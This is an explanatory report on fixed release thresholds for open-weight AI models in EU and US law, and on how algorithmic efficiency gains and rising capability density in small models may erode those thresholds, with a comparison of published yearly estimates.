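# Fixed release thresholds for open AI models and the effect of algorithmic efficiency gains

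## What is a fixed release threshold, and why might it fail?

A release threshold is a limit on the size of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or on the amount of computation used to train it, below which developers may publish the model for anyone to download. Models above the limit stay on their developers' servers, and outsiders can use them only through a website or a paid interface. A fixed threshold does not change over time. Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written several numbers of this kind into law, mostly for purposes other than controlling publication. Critics argue that a fixed threshold will not separate modest models from powerful ones for long, because training methods keep improving and small models soon do what only large ones could do before.

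### What a developer publishes

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts these numbers. A model's size is its number of parameters. A model has open weights if anyone can download its weights, run the model and modify it.

One advantage of open weights is that a hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending private data to another company. But the developer loses control of the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in its 2024 report on open models that a developer can watch for misuse if it offers access only through its own interface, but not once it has given the weights away. The developer also cannot take the weights back. Authorities can ask websites and data centres to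 remove a model, but NTIA pointed out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Small models can sit on private computers, so take-down requests are least effective against the models that a release threshold would allow.

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), this usually takes around 1% of the compute used for the main training run. A developer's safeguards therefore last only if the people who download the model choose to leave them in place.

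Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full capacity. In about a year, ten such chips would perform 10^23 FLOP, a thousand would perform 10^25, and ten thousand would perform 10^26.

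Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so training a small model on ten times as much data takes ten times the compute without changing its size. A limit on compute might therefore block a model that a limit on parameters would allow.

The other relevant distinction is between general models, which perform many kinds of task, and narrow models, which serve a single purpose or domain. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model trained on a broad range of internet text with 10^24 FLOP is likely general, but one trained with the same compute to play chess, model weather patterns or transcribe speech is not, if that is all it can do competently. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with less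 compute still counts as general if it turns out to be broadly capable.

### Tiered openness and the lines in current law

Tiered openness combines these ideas by letting developers publish small models, and perhaps narrow ones of any size, while keeping large general models closed. Universities, start-ups and hobbyists get models they can study and adapt, and the most dangerous abilities stay where somebody can monitor their use and withdraw access. This requires a rule for what counts as small, and the existing legal thresholds are the obvious choice.

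The EU's AI Act comes closest to a tiered system. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as posing systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

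*Article 53* exempts some developers of open models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the model under a free and open-source licence, together with the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. A licence that forbids commercial use, or that requires extra permission above some number of users, does not qualify. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes a model above 10^25 FLOP loses it and takes on heavier duties. Neither article forbids publication, however. The duty to mitigate risk might in some cases leave a developer with no responsible way to publish, but that would follow from the risk assessment, not the FLOP count.

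The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is the point at which a model starts to count as general-purpose. It comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding on developers, and applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose the number because it is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training set, and a recital of the AI Act treats models with at least one billion parameters as general-purpose. The Commission changed the value from an earlier draft after deciding that models from academic groups and research non-profits, several of them below 10^23 FLOP, were poor examples of what the Act should cover.

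California sets a higher threshold in *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), which defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy such a model. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification, copying", so it clearly covers releasing weights, and the resulting duty is still to report. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's RAISE Act (as amended in March 2026), Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill all use the same threshold.

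US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, also counted parameters, but set the number far higher than the AI Act's recital does. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with "at least tens of billions of parameters" that is usable in many contexts and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). For reporting, the order relied on compute, with thresholds of 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models that learned primarily from biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold for biology is a reason not to exempt narrow models automatically, because a model that knows only biology can still be dangerous. Companies above the thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, the ownership and protection of their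 weights, and the results of safety tests, but they did not need permission to publish.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. Its 2026 successor selects models by their cyber capabilities and relies on voluntary review (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In a 2024 report, the US agency NTIA considered whether to restrict the weights of dual-use models, monitor them and stay ready to act, or accept and promote openness. It recommended against restriction for now, finding too little evidence to conclude either that limits were warranted or that they never would be. The release threshold therefore remains largely a proposal. The thresholds in these laws all trigger duties rather than restrict release.

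### Why regulators count computation

The European Commission considered measuring models' capabilities directly, but judged that it was not feasible to list precisely the capabilities and tasks that make a model general. It used training compute instead, a single number that combines the size of the model with the amount of data and that developers can estimate fairly easily.

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for basing thresholds on training compute. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Evading the threshold is unattractive because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods will generally get a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold applies to rich companies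 and spares universities and start-ups. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, made this last point against proposals to replace thresholds with direct tests for dangerous capabilities. It argued that somebody would then have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that nobody seriously suspects of being dangerous.

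A model's abilities depend on compute, but only loosely. Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls quite smoothly as training compute increases. It is harder to predict what the model will be able to do. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, notes that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The institute replies that a fully correct answer is often what matters, as in arithmetic.

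Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters but cannot determine its training compute from the file. Heim and Koessler's list does not cover this advantage of parameter counts, which is of some use in a rule about publication. However, a parameter count leaves out the training data.

All of this supports using compute as an initial filter, which is different from using it as a release threshold. Heim and Koessler want compute to show regulators which models to examine, and they write that it should generally not determine which precautions a developer must ultimately take. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. *Transformer*, which strongly defends thresholds, calls it foolish to let compute alone decide whether a company may deploy a model. Under a release threshold, compute alone does decide, at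 least for models below the line. Mistakes are also harder to reverse. If a filter misses a dangerous small model, regulators can examine it later and its developer can withdraw it, but a developer can't withdraw open weights that other people have already downloaded.

### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early version of the argument against fixed thresholds in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on March 29, 2023. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month halt to the largest training runs, and he thought six months was far too short. He wanted a worldwide ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and he asked governments to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He considered an exception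 for models that work only on biology and don't learn from internet text, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. His institute later drafted a treaty on similar lines.

Yudkowsky's worry is more pressing for a release threshold than for his ceiling on training. If nobody may train a model above the ceiling, no stronger model exists for others to learn from. Under tiered openness, stronger models do exist behind their developers' interfaces, and other developers can train a small model on those models' outputs. This process, called distillation, can transfer abilities from models above the threshold to models below it without a large training run.

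By 2024, people with quite different politics were making the same objection. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter essay sceptical of AI regulation in general, compared compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, under which US regulators treat banks differently according to their size. Banks want to grow, so they tend to move towards the stricter rules, whereas AI companies want to use less compute because it costs money, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to do so. As an example, the essay reported that an open model from Cohere outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters, though OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, so the ratio is based on rumour. In a critique from the same year, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to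 mitigate risk".

Spelled out for the case of publication, the argument runs like this:

1. A fixed release threshold lets developers publish any model below a certain size or amount of training compute, and the number stays the same.
2. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods or data, keeps lowering the training compute that a given capability requires.
3. Small models gain across a wide range of tasks, so that new models under the line come to match older general models above it.
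4. Some ways of making a model more capable add little or nothing to the quantity that the threshold limits.
5. Developers use these gains and publish the results, and nobody can withdraw a published model.
6. So the open tier, meaning all the models that the threshold allows developers to publish, grows steadily more general, until it includes the abilities that lawmakers meant to keep closed.
7. Those abilities are still dangerous when they arrive under the line.
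8. So a fixed threshold stops doing the job that lawmakers gave it.

Almost everyone agrees that the compute needed for a given capability is falling, but they disagree about how fast. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the means to restrain advanced AI, collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold fall would take between just under seven months and a little over two years. Heim and Koessler accept the trend and expect it to weaken thresholds gradually. Lawmakers have noticed it too. The AI Act lists "algorithmic improvements" among the reasons for amending its thresholds, and California's legislature stated in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks.

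It is less clear that small models improve at everything. A model can match an older, larger one on popular tests and still know fewer facts or fail at long tasks. The open tier then becomes more useful without becoming as general as the tier above it. The claim that thresholds miss some gains depends partly on how the rules are written. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU counts all training compute, so some loopholes are smaller than they look. Neither counts the compute a model uses while answering, for instance on long chains of reasoning.

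When crossing a threshold brings duties, changes in the technology also lead to the opposite complaint, that the threshold covers too many models. Maldonado cites projections from the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, far more than the handful lawmakers had in mind. Because spending on training is rising while efficiency improves, the same fixed threshold can cover too many models from a company's point of view and still let through too much from a safety point of view.

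The conclusion depends on the premise that the abilities remain dangerous, and that premise gets the least argument. By the time a small open model can do what a large closed one did three years earlier, the closed models have improved, and defenders have had three years to use the stronger tools. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues more generally that when responsible developers reach the frontier first, everyone else has time to understand the new abilities and, if needed, build defences before those abilities spread. On that view, a fixed threshold still delays the spread, even if it becomes less effective over time. Whether the delay is long enough depends on the ability. A software company can patch a flaw in weeks, but a country cannot prepare for a new pathogen that fast.

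## How fast does the training compute needed for a given capability fall?

Estimates of this rate vary even more than the threefold to sixtyfold a year mentioned earlier, and one is below twofold. Some of the variation comes from poor data, because many leading developers keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to guess it. Researchers also measure different things and call all of them algorithmic progress.

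### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the least training compute needed to match a capability that some model has already shown. For example, if a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and it reaches a record score, catch-up progress concerns how soon anyone can reach that score with less compute. Frontier progress is the improvement in the company's next 10^26 FLOP model that comes from better methods.

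Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute for each model. Measuring frontier progress directly would require training a model with 2012 methods and today's compute, which no one has done. Researchers usually train models of several sizes with the old methods instead, measure how fast the results improve with compute, and extrapolate to current levels.

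Algorithmic progress in catching up to an existing capability can be much faster or slower than progress at the frontier. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), Aaron Scher argues that catch-up is faster because developers can distil a strong model once it exists, and because knowing that the goal is reachable tells them where to put their effort. Frontier progress could also be fast, however, because extra compute may bring diminishing returns there, in which case a better algorithm is worth a very large multiple of compute.

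A release threshold depends on catch-up. Write F(c, t) for the least training compute with which anyone can reach capability c at time t. If the threshold is fixed at T, capability c can enter the open tier once F(c, t) falls below T. If the least compute falls by a factor r every year, then

F(c, t) = F(c, 0) / r^t

and it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln r months. That is 7.6 months for r = 3, 3.6 months for r = 10 and 2 months for r = 60. A laboratory that gets more out of a budget far above T does not change the open tier until somebody repeats the result cheaply. A distilled model counts here like any other, because people can download it all the same, though whether its total should include the stronger model's compute is a separate dispute.

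### Pretraining data from 2012 to 2023

The standard figure, roughly 3× a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models on two sets of Wikipedia text and an older corpus, the Penn Treebank. The results are perplexity scores, a common way of expressing loss (lower is better). The researchers started from a known scaling law, in which a model's loss depends on its number of parameters N and the size of its training data D:

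loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a constant percentage every year, so a 2022 model enters the equation as a larger 2018 model trained on more data. Fitting the equation to the models gives the two growth rates. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the sum of these rates is the yearly gain in compute efficiency.

The compute needed for a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Of about 90 versions of the equation, the ten that best predicted held-out results gave a similar median of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study.

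The interval now looks too narrow. In February 2026 the study's lead author, Anson Ho, reported in Epoch AI's review of the field, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the interval is 1.5× to 64× when recalculated with updated data. The central estimate stayed at 3×.

The study also covers only pretraining, by design. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Much of what makes recent models useful comes from that later stage. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base versions had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores (52%, with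 a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov held perplexity fixed, not compute, so this result does not convert directly into a yearly factor. But it suggests that a rate based on pretraining alone is too low for a release threshold, since people download the finished model.

Extending Ho and colleagues' trend over 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But their data showed no gain as large as 10,000-fold, and they warned that some innovations help only large models while others stop helping as models grow. They did not think their work gave compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones.

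### Separating compute from better methods

Perplexity on old Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software. Models reach the top of benchmarks of practical ability within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve in capability minus difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. The paper fits this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimates a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, with the best models gaining about 0.55 units a year. The ECI uses the same method.

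To get from there to algorithmic progress, they related capability to training compute F:

C = k·log(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with a given increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Developers have raised compute and improved their methods at the same time, so the overall trend doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers therefore estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They had enough data for Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models in each. The average k across the three families was 0.168.

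Given k, each model's b follows from its capability and compute. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, log(F) must therefore fall by 0.297 / k a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* page gives the same figure without the caveats.

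The estimate is sensitive to errors in k, which is in the denominator of an exponent and was estimated from 12 models. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20×, because when extra compute improves capability less, the equation attributes more of the progress to better methods. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. Across the three model families, the estimates range from 1× to 50× a year.

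Other choices also change the estimate. Including distilled models adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and gives 5×. Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure gives about 3×, but this estimate is biased low because later models had both more compute and better methods. A plain regression on compute and date gives 20×. The headline 6× is for flagship models, the ones that set capability records. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, which is more relevant to a release threshold, gives about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

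In an appendix, they also tried a much simpler method. They took a narrow band of capability, found the first model in it and each later model that used less compute than any before, and drew a line through those points to estimate the yearly fall. The estimates from ten bands ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. They considered the method unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute, which would imply an improvement of 5^12 a year, or more than 200 million times.

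### Following the cheapest model at each score

Scher used this direct method as the main one, arguing that it makes little sense to reject it for lack of data because the preferred method in the Rosetta Stone paper estimates k from just 12 models. Scher also saw no principled reason to leave out distilled models, since developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. The analysis combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. It covered models from March 2023 to September 2025 whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".

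For a score of 20, the starting point is the compute used to train GPT-4, which was released on March 15, 2023, and was the first model in the data to pass that level, with a score of 21.5. Fifty-one models in the data reach 20 or more, but the trend includes only those that used less compute than every earlier model to reach that level. Eight qualify, from GPT-4 to a model dated July 15, 2025. A straight line through these eight points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, falls by a factor of 8.6 a year (0.93 orders of magnitude), or about 150 over the 28 months.

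Scher repeated this at every fifth point on the index. The yearly fall was 210× at a score of 25, 17× at 30, 30,000× at 45 and 2× at 50. The figure at 50 comes from a line joining two models released five weeks apart. The figure at 45 is so high because xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less compute. Scher acknowledged that nobody had found a tenfold better algorithm in that week. The median across levels was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with many record-setting models, and none to scores of 50 and above, was 57×, which Scher rounded to 60×.

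That last number depends heavily on the level at 45. Leaving out that level and keeping Scher's other weights gives about 25×. Scher's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, so the 60× in the title is better read as the top of a range.

As a sanity check, Scher compared two Qwen models. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (pieces of words), so its pretraining took about 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion FLOP. Adding 10% for post-training brings the total to 8.6 × 10^24. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP by a similar estimate and scored higher on the tests. This elevenfold fall is equivalent to about 47× a year, or more when counting the newer model's higher scores. Under Scher's trend of 57× a year, the gap would have been 7.1 months.

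The check is weak because Scher chose the two models partly for being near the efficiency record when they were released. The newer model also reasons at length before it answers. It used about 60 million output tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimated the cost at about $38, compared with $3.40. Reasoning doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the base versions, before post-training, were also very close in ability.

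A critic who debated the results with Scher online thought they depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The critic argued that the developers of both models had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made the models easy to catch up with. The critic wanted separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got 44× for the weighted average and 16× for the median. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, but noted that removing two data points had changed the average considerably.

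Scher also removed each record-setting model in turn and redrew the trend line. The estimated yearly fall ranged from about 8× to 33× at a score of 20, and from about 14× to 26× at 30. At 10, where only three models set records, it ranged from almost no fall to 10,000,000×. The estimates are therefore fairly robust in the middle of the scale but almost uninformative in some other parts, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

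Errors in the compute estimates are harder to deal with, because this method always uses the lowest estimate. If Epoch AI's estimate for a model is far too low, the model sets a false record, whereas an estimate that is far too high usually has no effect. Early versions of the analysis gave a fall of about 200× a year because of a couple of wrong entries, which Scher found and corrected. Smaller errors presumably remain. As more models come out each year, it becomes more likely that one of them has a far too low estimate, so the bias probably makes the fall look steeper than it is.

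The critic also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, or on the questions themselves. The index included tasks that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. Some evidence suggests this effect is small. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that laboratories advertise with ones they don't, and found models only 0.12 units stronger on the advertised set, a difference that could be chance. But that test only covered benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it doesn't settle whether the comparison with 2023 models is fair.

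Scher made a forecast that could test their disagreement. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by September 29, 2026, some model would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, and gave an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenth of DeepSeek's total, with a narrower interval. The two forecasts were not far apart, although the critic thought that a forecast on these terms would overstate real catch-up.

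The date has passed, and neither of them appears to have published a result. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the mix of tests over time, so a score of 65 in late 2026 may not represent the same capability as a 65 a year earlier. A fair check would have to score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the models trained with less compute on the same version of the index, using compute estimates of the same quality.

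### A cross-check from prices

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell, which doesn't require an estimate of training compute. They calculated the cost of running a model through an entire benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the price per token at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to autumn 2025 and include 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the estimate, they kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

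The training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Prices per token have fallen much faster at some capability levels, but newer models use many more tokens per question, so the cost of a correct answer falls more slowly than the price per token.

Competition and cheaper chips explain part of the decline. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can host them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline, about 3× a year, is their estimate of algorithmic progress in running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the GPQA Diamond figure as 3.22×, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×, and treats it as consistent with the pretraining rate of 2.7×.

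The two numbers measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its number of parameters, which grows with the square root of training compute. By that rule, a model that needs a third as much compute to run needs about a ninth as much to train. But better serving software also lowers prices without changing training compute. The price data could therefore fit training compute falling at a rate of 3× or 9×. The data do make the highest estimates less plausible, and Scher treated them as a small reason to lower the 20× to 60× figures.

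The study also found that the rate of price decline varied widely by level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and by only 1.7 for the lowest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the study had 21 price points from 19 models, and the result was consistent with no progress.

### Estimates from 2026 and the effect of scale

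Ho's review for Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho describes this as a rough personal judgement. Epoch AI's list of its own work, *AI software progress*, showed no newer yearly rate as of mid-September 2026. Ho criticises the evidence, including his own. One of his papers assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho finds some support in individual cases. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

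| Estimate | What it measures | Central yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a given perplexity, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (recalculated) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Compute for a given capability, flagship models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct method | Least compute within a capability band | 10× | 2× to 400× |
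| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | Least compute for a given index score | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Price of a given score, open models, net of hardware | 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| Epoch AI (Ho), 2026 | Judgement, all training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× |

These estimates are less independent than they appear in the table. Ho led or wrote most of them, and Scher depends on Epoch AI's compute figures. Still, for catch-up, 10× a year seems a fair central figure, with 3× as a slow case and 20× as a fast one. The 3× estimate covers only pretraining, and post-training has clearly mattered for open models. Scher's median of 16× includes post-training, but benchmark tuning, underestimated compute and longer reasoning all inflate it. Even the critic who raised most of these objections expected about 13× on Scher's measure.

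However, the rate may not be constant. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and a gain of 10× a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Ho finds that hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms don't look very different. Better training data probably explain a large part of the gain. The rest may come from methods that help more as training runs get bigger.

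Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023, which accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they found in other papers added less than another tenfold. The combined gain is under 100×, while the older trend implies 22,000×. They then compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. According to Ho's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that gap keeps widening, the missing gains appear at larger scales, and overall efficiency improves by about 2.2× a year at 10^23 FLOP. The experiments stopped at 10^18, so this estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

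Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a related but even lower rate, about 1.6× a year, when the data and model size stay fixed. Developers of open models can change both, so 1.6× is more of a lower bound than a forecast.

If scale matters this much, a threshold at 10^23 FLOP may erode more slowly than one at 10^25, because the gains that make large runs efficient are smaller in small runs. The price study's figures, 1.7× for the weakest models and 31× for the strongest, are consistent with this. Scher's levels fit the pattern only loosely. The falls at scores of 15 and 20 were slower than those at 30 and 35, but the fall at 5 was about as fast as the one at 30.

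The rate also seems to depend on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the near-best score achievable with a given amount of pretraining compute on each of six benchmarks. They fitted this boundary on earlier models and checked it against later ones. It held on four of the six tasks, with an error below 2%, but kept moving up in mathematics. If the compute needed for a given score were falling tenfold a year on every task, the boundary should have moved on all of them, unless models were already near the top of some tests. The boundary also tracks strong models in general, whereas Scher tracks the single model that needed the least compute, which is the one a release threshold has to account for. But the result makes it unlikely that the compute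 needed falls at the same rate for every ability, and models under a fixed threshold would probably gain mathematical skill well before some other abilities.

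## How fast do small models catch up with large ones, and what can they not match?

The rates in the last section apply to thresholds set in FLOP. A threshold that counts parameters probably erodes faster, because developers can keep a model small and train it on much more data. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training a 65-billion-parameter model on the smaller dataset takes about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on the larger one takes 7.2 × 10^23. A compute threshold would treat these two models almost alike. A parameter threshold of 10 billion would let the developer publish the 8-billion model, however well it performed.

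### Capability density and the Densing Law

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, wanted to compare how much ability models of different sizes pack into each parameter. They call this capability density:

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. Density is effective size divided by actual size, so a 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 gets the same test scores as a 12-billion-parameter reference model.

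To work out effective sizes, the researchers needed a curve linking the size of a reference model to its test scores. They trained small models in six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then fitted a scaling law for how loss falls as size and data grow, the same kind that Ho and colleagues used for perplexity. Models this small do little better than guessing on real tests, so the researchers used larger models from the MiniCPM-3 family to link loss to test scores. To find any other model's effective size, they converted its score to a loss, and that loss to the size of a reference model trained on one trillion tokens.

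They did this for 29 open base models, starting with the first Llama in February 2023. The scores came from five benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, BBH for logical reasoning, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The highest density of any model so far, written ρ_max, grew exponentially. This is the Densing Law:

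ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

Here t is the number of days since Llama 1 came out. The fitted value of A is about 0.0073, so the maximum density doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. The researchers also give a doubling time of 3.3 months, which corresponds to A rounded down to 0.007. A later version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density would rise about 11-fold in a year, compared with 14-fold if it doubled every 95 days.

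In one of the paper's examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released on February 1, 2024, matched Mistral-7B, released 127 days earlier on September 27, 2023. Equal scores mean equal effective sizes, so MiniCPM's density is higher by the ratio of the models' actual sizes, 7 / 2.4 ≈ 2.9. The fitted trend predicts an increase of e^(0.0073 × 127) ≈ 2.5 times over that period, so density grew slightly faster than the trend between these two models.

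Like Scher's estimates for compute, the law follows record-setting models, and one inflated score can set a record. Xiao and colleagues took most scores from developers' technical reports. They excluded post-trained models because the tuning data may resemble the test questions, but they acknowledge that many base models have seen such data too. They are also part of the team that makes MiniCPM, whose models are among the densest. Because their reference models all have fewer than one billion parameters, they had to extrapolate the effective sizes of large models, although two models with tens of billions of parameters fell close to the curve.

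On MMLU, the only benchmark the researchers tracked over a longer period, density doubled about every 144 days before ChatGPT's release and about every 95 days afterwards. They attribute the rise in density largely to more and cleaner training data. Compressing large models was less effective, and of the pruned or distilled models they checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. Developers possibly hadn't trained the others for long enough.

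### What fits on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag more practically, as how far behind the frontier a model must be to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. The card's memory must hold the model's weights, a cache of the text it is working on, and some overhead. With weights compressed to about four bits each and a context of 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, an Nvidia RTX 4090 can run models of up to about 28 billion parameters, and the newer RTX 5090 up to about 40 billion. These sizes are close to the "tens of billions of parameters" in the 2023 US executive order.

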